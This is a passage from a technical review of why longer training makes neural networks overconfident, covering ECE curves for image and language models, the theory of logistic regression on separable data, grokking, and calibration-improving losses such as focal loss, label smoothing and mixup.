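Nine years after the first curve, Xie and colleagues plotted ECE itself, measured on validation data during training, for three models. They trained a ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, on CIFAR-10 from random weights. The other two models were already pretrained. One was ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, a vision transformer that cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The other was the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that simple search methods fail to answer.

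In all three models, validation ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little. At the end of training, test ECE and error were 3.4% and 5.4% for the ResNet-50, 9.6% and 12.4% for the vision transformer, and 17.2% and 18.7% for Llama3-8B. If Llama3-8B was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 98.6%, although it was right only 81.3% of the time. Its overconfidence would then have been close to the maximum possible for its error rate.

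The ResNet-50 had a weight decay of 0.0005, so an ordinary amount of regularisation did not prevent the rise, though it may have reduced it. Guo and colleagues followed the original training recipes, and Joo and Chung give the usual weight decay for a ResNet as 0.0001. The 110-layer ResNet without stochastic depth ended with an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100 in 2017, compared with 9.0% for the 101-layer one in 2026. The difference is in the direction expected from the weight-decay sweeps, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

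ECE measures how far confidence is from accuracy, but not whether it is too high or too low, and these curves do not include mean confidence. The case that they show overconfidence therefore rests on what Xie and colleagues found when they looked at individual images.

### Epochs 40, 60 and 200

They examined the ResNet-50's features, the numbers the network computes for a picture just before its last layer turns them into logits. They used t-SNE to plot each picture as a point on a plane, so that pictures with similar features lay close together, and shaded each point by the network's confidence.

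| | Epoch 40 | Epoch 60 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lowest of the three | Higher | Highest |
| ECE | Highest of the three | Lowest | Higher again |
| Clusters of pictures | Poorly defined | Clearer | Most compact |
| Low-confidence pictures | Many | Near the cluster boundaries | Almost none |

The claim that early models are better calibrated holds only from about epoch 60 onwards. ECE was higher at epoch 40 than at epoch 200, so comparing only these two checkpoints would suggest that longer training improves calibration.

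The high ECE at epoch 40 could reflect underconfidence or overconfidence, and the two have different implications for the hypothesis. The many low-confidence pictures suggest that the network may have been underconfident. If so, its confidence started below its accuracy, caught up around epoch 60 and then overtook it, as the hypothesis predicts. But the network may instead have been overconfident at epoch 40, in which case the gap first shrank and then grew, and confidence rose faster than accuracy only later in training.

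At epoch 60, low-confidence images mostly lay between clusters, where the network could plausibly confuse two classes. By epoch 200, almost no low-confidence images remained. t-SNE distorts distances, so its plots are better as illustrations than as measurements.

A second analysis gives more direct evidence. Xie and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into a certain and an uncertain group by the network's confidence at epoch 60, and tracked each group's mean confidence. The network stayed highly confident on the certain group throughout, and its confidence on the uncertain group rose steadily until it was almost as high.

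Two things weaken this evidence. Pictures chosen for low confidence at one checkpoint will tend to have higher confidence at the next, because some of the low values were temporary. More importantly, the analysis tracks each group's confidence but not its accuracy, and it is unclear from the description whether the pictures were held out. If they came from the training set, high confidence in them would be justified by the end of training.

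They also tested whether the change affected the features or only the last layer. They averaged the features of each class into a prototype and classified pictures by how closely their features pointed in the same direction as each prototype. The ECE of these predictions was also lowest at epoch 60 and then rose. This comparison doesn't use the length of the features, so the rise suggests that their directions had changed too, with each class more tightly bunched around its prototype. The exact ECE also depends on the scaling factor used to turn the similarities into probabilities.

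The features of two language models changed in a similar way during fine-tuning on SciQ, a set of science questions. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose by 0.4 points. Qwen3-8B-Base is a weaker example because its accuracy rose more than its ECE did. Accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7%, while ECE rose from 2.4% to 3.1%. SciQ also has only 1,000 validation questions and 1,000 test questions, so an ECE difference this small could be partly due to chance.

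### How far the 2026 curves can be trusted

Xie and colleagues use these findings to motivate their own remedy, so they had a reason to look for cases in which an early checkpoint is better calibrated. They trained eight models and plotted ECE over time for three. The lowest point of a noisy curve also tends to look better than it is, because the checkpoint with the lowest ECE is likely to have done well on the validation data partly by chance. This matters most for ARC-Challenge, which has only 299 validation questions. With so few answers divided into 20 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE of several per cent. However, chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the finished model's ECE was 17.2% on 1,172 test questions.

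The remedy provides some independent support. It keeps a frozen copy of the early model and adds terms to the loss that keep later predictions close to what that copy implies. Using a later, more accurate checkpoint as the frozen copy instead raised the final ECE on all six datasets tested, from 0.5% to 2.1% on CIFAR-10. The early checkpoints therefore held useful information about uncertainty that the later ones had partly lost.

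With the early copy, the ResNet-50 was as accurate after a full-length run as with ordinary training, and its ECE was 0.5% instead of 3.4%. Like the weight-decay experiments, this is evidence that longer training alone is not enough to cause overconfidence, because the effect of the extra epochs depended on what the loss rewarded.

### The learning rate changed at the same time

In both studies, the image networks trained from random weights reached their turning point close to a cut in the learning rate. In the 2026 run on CIFAR-10, ECE was lowest at epoch 60, when Xie and colleagues first cut the learning rate. On Tiny-ImageNet, they first cut it at epoch 40, and the early model they selected with validation data came from that epoch. In 2017, the sustained rise in log loss followed the first cut, at epoch 250.

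The turn came after 60 epochs in one case and 250 in another, each time near the first cut in the learning rate. This suggests that the number of epochs alone isn't responsible, although the networks and datasets also differ. A plausible explanation is that a high learning rate keeps the weights moving too much for the network to fit every training picture. Cutting the rate would let it fit them, after which confidence could grow more than accuracy.

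ECE can also rise without a sudden cut in the learning rate. It rose after an early minimum in both the vision transformer and Llama3-8B, whose learning rates fell smoothly. The vision transformer's early model came from epoch 5. Both networks were pretrained, which may have let them fit their new training data quickly.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt provide evidence from networks trained without weight decay, for which they report a single learning rate and no schedule. Some networks stopped training when their own validation log loss had not improved for ten epochs, while others trained longer because the average of several networks was still improving. The longer-trained networks made fewer errors on average, but their calibration was generally worse and their log loss was higher. This matches the 2017 pattern, apparently without any cut in the learning rate. One could separate the effects of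 training length and the learning rate cut in a ResNet by making the first cut at epoch 30 in one run and epoch 120 in another, then checking whether the turning point moves with the cut.

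## Logistic regression: why gradient descent keeps raising confidence

The networks in these experiments had many layers, changing learning rates and several kinds of regularisation, which makes it hard to see why their confidence kept rising. Logistic regression is simple enough for the reason to be worked out exactly. It has a single layer and, in its basic form, two classes, and it can be trained with log loss at a fixed learning rate and without regularisation. If some setting of its weights classifies every training example correctly, its confidence rises for as long as training lasts.

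### A training loss with no minimum

Let $x$ be an input, written as a list of numbers, and let its label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The model has one weight for each number. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w\cdot x$. It then gives class $+1$ the probability

$$\sigma(w\cdot x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

This is softmax with two classes, and the score is the difference between their logits. The sign of the score determines the answer, and its size determines the confidence, which is $\sigma(|w\cdot x|)$. The log loss on $n$ training examples is

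$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\right)$$

The quantity $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ is the margin of example $i$, which is positive when the model classifies that example correctly.

If some weights classify every training example correctly, the training data are linearly separable, meaning that a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, divides the two classes. Every margin is positive under these weights, so doubling them doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss closer to zero, but it never reaches zero, so no finite weights minimise it.

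Training data are often separable when each input contains many numbers. If each input has at least as many numbers as there are training examples, and no input is a weighted sum of the others, then for any set of labels, even random ones, some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. A training set can therefore be separable even when no model could predict new examples perfectly.

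Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent increases the weights without limit when the training data are separable. Wherever the weights are, moving them slightly in a separating direction lowers the logistic loss, so the gradient is never zero. But with a small enough fixed learning rate, gradient descent drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if every training margin grows to infinity.

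### Growth like the logarithm of training time

A model with one weight and one training example, $x=1$ with label $+1$, shows how fast this happens. The slope of its loss is $-1/(1+e^{w})$, which is close to $-e^{-w}$ once $w$ is large. If $t$ is training time (the number of steps times the learning rate) and the steps are small, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx e^{-w}\quad\text{so}\quad e^{w}\approx t+\text{constant}\quad\text{and}\quad w\approx\ln t$$

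The gradient shrinks as the weight grows, so growth slows but never stops. The weight doubles between time 100 and time 10,000, and does not double again until time 100 million.

Soudry and colleagues prove the general version. On separable data the weights follow

$$w(t)=\hat{w}\ln t+\rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its boundary is the maximum-margin separator, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the first term eventually dominates and the weights converge in direction to $\hat{w}$. The starting weights don't affect this direction. The nearest examples determine it because each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-\text{margin}}$, so late in training the examples with the smallest margins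 contribute nearly all of the gradient.

The weight vector's direction approaches its final direction slowly, with the distance between them shrinking like $1/\ln t$ while the training loss shrinks like $1/t$. The boundary can therefore still be moving long after the training loss has become tiny. But the predicted class of any new example that is not exactly on the final boundary eventually stops changing, and from then on only the confidence in that prediction rises.

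For a new example whose distance from the boundary is $a$ times that of the nearest training examples, ignoring $\rho(t)$ gives a confidence of

$$\sigma(a\ln t)=\frac{1}{1+t^{-a}}$$

An example half as far from the decision boundary as the nearest training examples has a confidence of 91% at time 100 and 99% at time 10,000. An example a tenth as far has 61% and 72%. The weights grow only logarithmically with training time, but the shortfall from 100% confidence shrinks as a power of it. In the limit, every confidence is 100%, so the overconfidence gap equals the error rate.

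### A fixed classifier that is right 80% of the time

Suppose that the answers have stopped changing, that 80% of them are right on new data, and that every score has the same size $s$. The test log loss is

$$0.8\ln(1+e^{-s})+0.2\ln(1+e^{s})$$

Its slope with respect to $s$ simplifies to

$$\sigma(s)-0.8$$

This is confidence minus accuracy, so in this example the slope of the test loss equals the overconfidence gap. The loss falls while the classifier is underconfident, reaches its minimum when confidence equals accuracy, at $s=\ln 4$ (about 1.39), and rises once the classifier is overconfident. The training loss in the table is for a classifier that gets every training example right with scores of the same size.

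| Score size $s$ | Confidence | Accuracy | Test log loss | Training log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 80% | 1.01 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 80% | 2.00 | 0.00005 |

Training loss falls all the way down the table, so you can't tell from it when the classifier has passed the best score size. Once $s$ exceeds about 3.3 (96% confidence), the test loss is higher than 0.69, the loss from always giving both classes 50%. For large $s$, the test loss is close to $0.2s$. Since scores grow like $\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, the test loss does too.

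Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, validation loss must eventually grow at least in proportion to $\ln t$.

### An image network trained for 4,000 epochs

They also trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. The table gives the norm of the last layer's weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares and measures their overall size.

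| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training error | Validation error | Validation log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The norm grew roughly as the theory predicts, by about 2.2 on average each time the number of epochs doubled. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 the network's error hardly changed, so it was close to a fixed classifier, but its validation loss still rose by 17%. If wrong answers accounted for nearly all of the final loss, their average log loss was about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the correct class.

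This network's validation loss rose even though the learning rate was constant. That makes it less likely that the learning-rate cuts in the 2017 and 2026 experiments were necessary for the loss to start rising, although they may have made it rise sooner. The loss was already rising between epochs 50 and 100, before the network had fitted all its training pictures, a stage the theorem does not cover. Neither the table nor the 2017 curve shows mean confidence, so the evidence for overconfidence is indirect.

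Soudry and colleagues conclude that people should decide when to stop training by looking at validation error, not validation loss. They think the loss rises only because the weights are getting larger, not because the model is getting worse. This is reasonable for someone who uses only the model's answers, but the model is getting worse for someone who acts on its probabilities, as in the medical example.

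### A calibrated model along the way

The maximum-margin theorem describes where unlimited training leads, but not whether the model is well calibrated at some point along the way. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that it is under certain assumptions. They assume that inputs follow a normal distribution and that each label is random, with probabilities given by a logistic regression with true weights $w^*$. Even the true weights therefore make errors on new data. The training set is still separable because the inputs vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples.

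In the simulation, each of the 1,000 training examples had 2,000 input features. The first 100 true weights were 1 and the rest were 0. On new data, log loss and error both fell at first, then rose as gradient descent came close to fitting every label. In the CIFAR-10 network, however, error kept falling. Long training can therefore make a model's answers worse, as well as its probabilities. When it does, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows because confidence rises while accuracy falls.

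In the proof's simplest case, where the true weights have a finite norm, training stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than the true weights' loss on the same data. That loss is well above zero because the labels are partly random, and a model that goes far below it is fitting the randomness. Wu and colleagues show that just before training stops, the norm of the model's weights is at most twice that of the true weights. When the norm is limited, the loss on a large training set is close to the loss on new data, so the stopped model's log loss on new data is close to the lowest possible.

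The step from log loss to calibration rests on two inequalities. Let $C$ be the average squared difference between the model's probability for an input and the true one. Then

$$\text{excess error}\;\le\;2\sqrt{C}\;\le\;\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\text{excess log loss}}$$

As the training set grows, the stopped model's excess log loss (the amount above the best possible value) shrinks to zero, so its probabilities approach the true ones and its error approaches the minimum. This is stronger than having a low ECE, because a calibrated but uninformative model would still have a $C$ well above zero.

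If training never stops, log loss on new data grows without limit, and $C$ stays above a positive constant. That constant depends on how strongly the inputs predict the labels, not on the number of training examples, so more data doesn't help if the number of dimensions grows at least as fast.

Large weights are only part of the problem. For some of these datasets, Wu and colleagues prove that any linear classifier that fits all $n$ training labels has an excess error of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving that bound requires raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. Temperature scaling could correct such a classifier's confidence but not this error.

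Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026, *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*) found that early stopping has a similar advantage for accuracy when the logistic model isn't exactly right. Their data form two overlapping clouds, one for each class, with a fixed share of the labels flipped. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% flipped labels, error on new data fell and then rose as training continued. They prove that for some types of data, no method can guarantee that error shrinks faster with the number of examples than it does under gradient descent stopped at the right time.

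Both stopping rules use the true weights, which are unknown in practice. Wu and colleagues compare the training loss with that of the true weights, and Buna and colleagues stop when the model's weight vector is four times as long as the true one. The theorems therefore prove that a good stopping time exists, but they do not give a way to find it from data.

### Longer training as weaker regularisation

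Wu and colleagues also compare stopped gradient descent with L2 regularisation, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the training loss, where $\|w\|$ is the norm of the weights. For plain gradient descent this is equivalent to weight decay. They match a run of $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ with a penalty of strength

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\eta t}$$

With this match, the norm of the stopped weights is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the regularised weights, and the angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees. This holds for every stopping time and any smooth convex loss, if training starts from zero and the learning rate is small enough.

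Training for twice as long therefore corresponds to halving the penalty. In this model, training too long and regularising too little are nearly the same thing, so it is hard to treat them as rival causes of overconfidence.

For calibration, however, the bounds are loose. Suppose the regularised version of the 80% classifier has the ideal score size of 1.39, which gives 80% confidence. The theorem allows the stopped version to have the same direction but 3.415 times the norm, which gives a score size of 4.73 and 99% confidence. It also allows 0.585 times the norm, which gives 69% confidence.

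Late in training on separable data, the distance between the two sets of weights shrinks to zero if the examples nearest the boundary span all the directions in the data. Otherwise, the distance can grow without limit, as Wu and colleagues show with a two-point dataset. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) finds a related result for exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies the weights at each step instead of adding to them. Stopping it early has guarantees much like those of penalizing how far the weights move from their starting values.

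The model with one weight shows why a small penalty may not be enough. With a penalty, the weight stops growing when

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}=\lambda w$$

For $\lambda=0.0005$, $w$ stops growing at about 5.8, where confidence is 99.7%. Stopping the growth at 80% confidence would take a $\lambda$ of about 0.14, nearly 300 times as large. These values depend on the size of the input, so they don't carry over to a ResNet. But they show that a penalty can end the growth and still leave confidence far too high, which is consistent with the weight-decay experiments.

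### Overconfidence with a finite minimum

This endless growth requires separable data. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) explains that gradient descent converges to a single finite minimum when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Once gradient descent has converged, more epochs don't change the model.

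Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that the finished model is overconfident even when the data follow a logistic model. They assume normally distributed inputs with $d$ numbers each, $n$ training examples with $n$ much larger than $d$, and no regularisation. When $d$ and $n$ are both large, the true frequency is below the predicted probability at every prediction above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

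The cause is estimation error. Let $v$ be the fitted weights, $\theta$ the angle between them and the true weights $w^*$, and $Z$ a standard normal random number. When the model predicts a probability $p$, it exceeds the true frequency by

$$p-\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w^*\|}{\|v\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p)+\sin\theta\,\|w^*\|\,Z\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the score that gives the probability $p$. If the fitted weights are too long, the first factor is below 1, and the true score is closer to zero than the model's score. A wrong direction has a similar effect through $\cos\theta$, because part of the model's score then comes from directions that carry no information about the label. For example, if both sets of weights have length 1 and the angle is 30 degrees, the model's predictions of 90% come true only about 86% of the time.

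Bai and colleagues tested the theory on between 400 and 10,000 examples, each with 100 input numbers. The fitted models were overconfident at every sample size, and more so with fewer examples. The team also trained a multi-class version on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures from five classes, each with 3,072 input numbers. It was overconfident on the real labels and also on artificial labels, which were drawn from a fitted model so that the logistic model would be correct for them.

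The result has exceptions. If the number of inputs is fixed and the sample grows without limit, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely. Bai and colleagues also constructed a replacement for the function $\sigma$ that makes the fitted model slightly underconfident for predictions between 50% and 51%.

Training length still has some effect in this setting. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights begins with a confidence of 50% and ends at a slightly overconfident minimum, so confidence must overtake accuracy at some point during training. But the ratio of inputs to examples limits how overconfident the model becomes. Doubling the amount of data roughly halves the final calibration error, while training for twice as many epochs after convergence doesn't change it.

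### From one layer to many

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the maximum-margin result to linear networks of any depth, whose decision boundaries are flat however many layers they have. It also shows that the result fails for losses that shrink too slowly as the margin grows.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, go further, to networks with curved boundaries. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its outputs by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Many ordinary image networks have this property once their bias terms, the constants added in each layer, are removed. $L$ is then the number of layers. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is right, Lyu and Li prove that

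$$\|w(t)\|\;\text{ grows like }\;(\ln t)^{1/L}$$

The weights of a deep network therefore grow more slowly than those of logistic regression. But its logits scale with the $L$-th power of the weight norm, so they also grow like $\ln t$, whatever the depth.

Longer training also has a benefit. Lyu and Li divide the smallest training margin by $\|w\|^L$ to remove the effect of scale, and prove that a smoothed version of this ratio never falls. In their experiments, longer training made networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the pictures, on both training and test data.

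They also trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 10,000 epochs with two learning-rate rules. With a constant rate, the scale-free margin rose very slowly. With a rate that increased as the loss fell, the training loss was below $10^{-800}$ after 9,000 epochs, which requires margins of more than 1,800. The size of the logits therefore depends on the learning-rate rule as well as the number of epochs.

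For networks with ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative values with zero, the proof assumes infinitely small steps and no weight decay. It also relies on an exact scaling rule, which the skip connections of a ResNet break. The proof is therefore better evidence that logits can grow in deep networks than that they grow at this rate in ordinary training.

### When test accuracy catches up late

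In grokking, a network fits its training set early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied it mainly with addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to zero at 113, like hours on a clock. In the main experiments, the networks trained on 40% of all possible pairs of numbers.

Once training accuracy reached 100%, the gradient lined up closely with the direction that only makes the logits larger. The cosine of the angle between them reached 0.9 in the output layers, where 1 would mean the same direction. Most of each update raised confidence without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues argue that this is why accuracy on new sums improves so late.

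Without regularisation, this growth can even end learning. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so when the correct logit is far enough above the others, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to exactly zero. The correct class then no longer contributes to the gradient. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that in the standard 32-bit format this happens at a margin of about 16.6, measured against all other classes combined.

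Prieto and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. First, they replaced the exponentials in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, which avoids the rounding. The networks then generalised late in training without any regularisation, even though their weights kept growing. Second, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, and one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long delay.

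These experiments did not measure calibration, but they matter for the hypothesis because accuracy can rise sharply after confidence has become extreme. If a network is nearly certain of its answers while most are wrong, its overconfidence gap is close to the maximum. If it later gets every answer right, the gap cannot be positive, however large the logits are, so stopping training early could leave the network at its most overconfident.

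Barron and colleagues fixed the rounding error and measured how far the margins then grow. They used strong weight decay and the optimiser AdamW, which has a constant, $\epsilon$, that limits how much it enlarges small gradients. With $\epsilon$ at its default value of $10^{-8}$, the margin levelled off at about 18, which corresponds to a confidence above 99.999998%. Without weight decay, margins kept rising. The high confidence was justified on this task, because the repaired networks also reached 100% accuracy on new sums. Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

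Modular addition has an exact rule and no wrong labels, so accuracy can reach 100%. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the labels are partly random and accuracy has a ceiling below 100%, so confidence that keeps rising must eventually exceed that ceiling.

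## Training losses that limit confidence

With log loss and one label per picture, raising a network's confidence in the label of a training example always lowers the loss, right up to 100%. If this is why long training makes networks overconfident, a loss that pushes less strongly towards 100% should reduce the overconfidence with the same number of epochs. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues tested one such loss in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020). They also followed a network trained with ordinary log loss in more detail than the 2017 study had.

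### Right and wrong answers over 350 epochs

The network was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Its learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100. Log loss and entropy were measured on the test images at each epoch, separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

After epoch 150, average test log loss and test ECE both rose markedly. Log loss on right answers kept falling, so the rise in average log loss came entirely from wrong answers. Entropy fell throughout training for both right and wrong answers, so the network became more confident in both.

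However, the group of pictures the network gets wrong changes during training. As the network improves, it gets the easier pictures right, and those it still gets wrong may have the highest losses. This could explain some of the rise in the wrong-answer curve, but not the rise in the overall average, because the test set stays the same.

A ResNet-50 trained on this schedule had an error rate of 4.95% and an ECE of 4.35%, so it was almost as overconfident as its error rate allowed. It was more than 99% confident in its answers on 95.9% of the test images, but only 96.7% of those answers were right.

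Mukhoti and colleagues also sorted the training pictures into 25 bins by the network's confidence at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 350. Over time, all the pictures moved towards the top bin, which begins at 96%. Pictures were still moving up from lower bins at epoch 350, even though the network had classified every training picture correctly by epoch 300, as the theory of logistic regression predicts. However, as in 2017, test log loss began to rise just as the learning rate fell.

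### Focal loss

Focal loss, which comes from object detection, multiplies log loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes surer of the correct class:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the loss is reduced as $p$ rises. With $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary log loss. With $\gamma=3$ and $p=0.9$, the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ is $0.1^3=0.001$, so the loss drops from 0.105 to about 0.0001.

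Training follows the gradient of the loss, and the gradient doesn't shrink by quite the same factor. Mukhoti and colleagues show that in the last layer it equals the gradient of log loss multiplied by

$$g(p,\gamma)=(1-p)^{\gamma}-\gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

| Probability of correct class | Log loss | Focal loss, $\gamma=3$ | Gradient relative to log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
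| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.00000001 | 0.000004 |

Focal loss has a larger gradient than log loss when the network gives the correct class a probability below about 25%. Above that, the gradient soon becomes very small. If $\gamma$ is 7 or more, it already almost vanishes at a probability of about 50%, and training fails.

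Focal loss slows the growth of confidence but does not stop it, because for an example with a single label the loss is still lowest at 100% confidence. In the model with one weight and one training example, the weight grows roughly like $\ln t/(\gamma+1)$ instead of $\ln t$. At time 10,000, confidence is about 95% with focal loss at $\gamma=3$, compared with 99.99% with log loss. Focal loss would not reach 99.99% until about time 600 trillion.

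There is also a link to entropy. For $\gamma$ of at least 1 and a single label, Mukhoti and colleagues prove that

$$\text{focal loss}\;\ge\;\text{log loss}-\gamma H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the network's probabilities. The right-hand side is log loss with a bonus for spreading probability over several classes. An inequality doesn't show where the minimum lies, so they also computed it directly for two classes. If 80% of a group of identical-looking examples belong to one class, log loss is lowest when the network gives that class 80%. Focal loss with $\gamma=3$ is lowest at about 59%.

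Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, and with unlimited data it would make a network underconfident. Networks trained with it are well calibrated only when this effect roughly cancels the overconfidence that comes from fitting the training labels too closely. On film reviews with two classes, a network trained with $\gamma=3$ had an ECE of 16.1% and a best temperature of 0.5, which means it was severely underconfident. The ECE was 3.1% with $\gamma=2$ and 7.4% with log loss.

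### Evidence from the weights

If large weights cause the overconfidence, focal loss should keep them smaller. Mukhoti and colleagues compared four ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, one trained with log loss and three with focal loss at $\gamma=1$, 2 and 3. The last layer's weights were at first larger with focal loss than with log loss, but became smaller between epochs 150 and 250, around when the log-loss network's calibration was getting worse. After epoch 150, log loss on test images that the networks misclassified rose in all four, but much less in those trained with focal loss.

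The timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because batch normalisation and weight decay make weight norms hard to interpret in a deep network. They therefore repeated the comparison with a two-weight logistic regression that had neither, using 4,000 training examples with 10% of the labels flipped. Both losses produced the same decision boundary, but log loss produced much larger weights, and nearly all of that model's wrong answers had a confidence above 90%. This is good evidence about the weights but weaker evidence about calibration, because an example with a flipped label looks like any other, so even a perfectly calibrated model would get it wrong with about 90% confidence.

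The main experiments used $\gamma=5$ when the correct class had a probability below 0.2 and $\gamma=3$ otherwise. After the same 350 epochs, the ResNet-50's ECE was 1.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.4% under log loss, and 4.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 17.5%. Its error hardly changed on either dataset. Stopping the log-loss run at the epoch with the lowest validation ECE also improved calibration, but test error was significantly higher.

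### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps log loss but changes the labels. With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $\alpha$, the correct class gets a target of $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and every other class gets $\alpha/K$. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss on a training example is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets, which requires the correct logit to exceed each of the others by

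$$\ln\frac{0.91}{0.01}=\ln 91\approx 4.5$$

At that difference the loss is 0.50. If the difference grows to 10, confidence rises to 99.96% and the loss rises to 0.90, because each wrong class now has far less than its 1% target. Training therefore pushes the logits back towards a finite value. Once they settle there, further epochs do not push the network to become more confident in its training pictures.

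Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing often improves both accuracy and calibration. They also found that it groups the features of each class into tight clusters, and the logits lose information about which classes resemble each other. This makes the network a much worse teacher for distillation, in which a second network learns by copying the first one's probabilities. In the 2026 experiments, the overconfident ResNet-50 also had tight clusters at epoch 200. Since smoothing produces these clusters while lowering confidence, their presence alone doesn't show that a network is overconfident.

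In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2022) introduced margin-based label smoothing, a milder version that penalises only differences between logits that exceed a chosen margin.

### The confidence penalty and mixup

A confidence penalty rewards entropy directly. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) subtracts $\beta H$ from the log loss, where $\beta$ sets the strength. This too gives a finite target. If the correct logit exceeds all the others by the same amount $w$, the loss is lowest when

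$$w\,p=\frac{1}{\beta}$$

With ten classes, a penalty strength of $\beta=0.1$ allows a confidence of 99.96%, while $\beta=0.3$ limits it to about 85%. On handwritten digits, a small network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. With the penalty or label smoothing, the probabilities were more spread out.

Mixup blends two training pictures and their labels. For example, a blend of 70% of a cat picture and 30% of a dog picture has targets of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". A network that gave "cat" 100% would have a high loss on this blend, so it has to learn intermediate confidences. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports better calibration on both images and text.

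### The losses compared in 2026

Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with several of these methods, three times each. They used a smoothing strength of 0.05, $\gamma=2$ for focal loss and a margin of 10 for margin-based smoothing.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet ECE | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 3.36% | 94.57% | 9.19% | 76.75% | 5.54% | 64.45% |
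| Label smoothing | 3.74% | 94.78% | 3.96% | 76.77% | 3.78% | 63.58% |
| Margin-based smoothing | 3.51% | 94.54% | 8.62% | 77.41% | 1.42% | 64.44% |
| Focal loss | 1.81% | 94.40% | 1.77% | 75.88% | 1.57% | 62.94% |
| Mixup | 1.74% | 95.01% | 5.40% | 77.78% | 3.30% | 63.58% |

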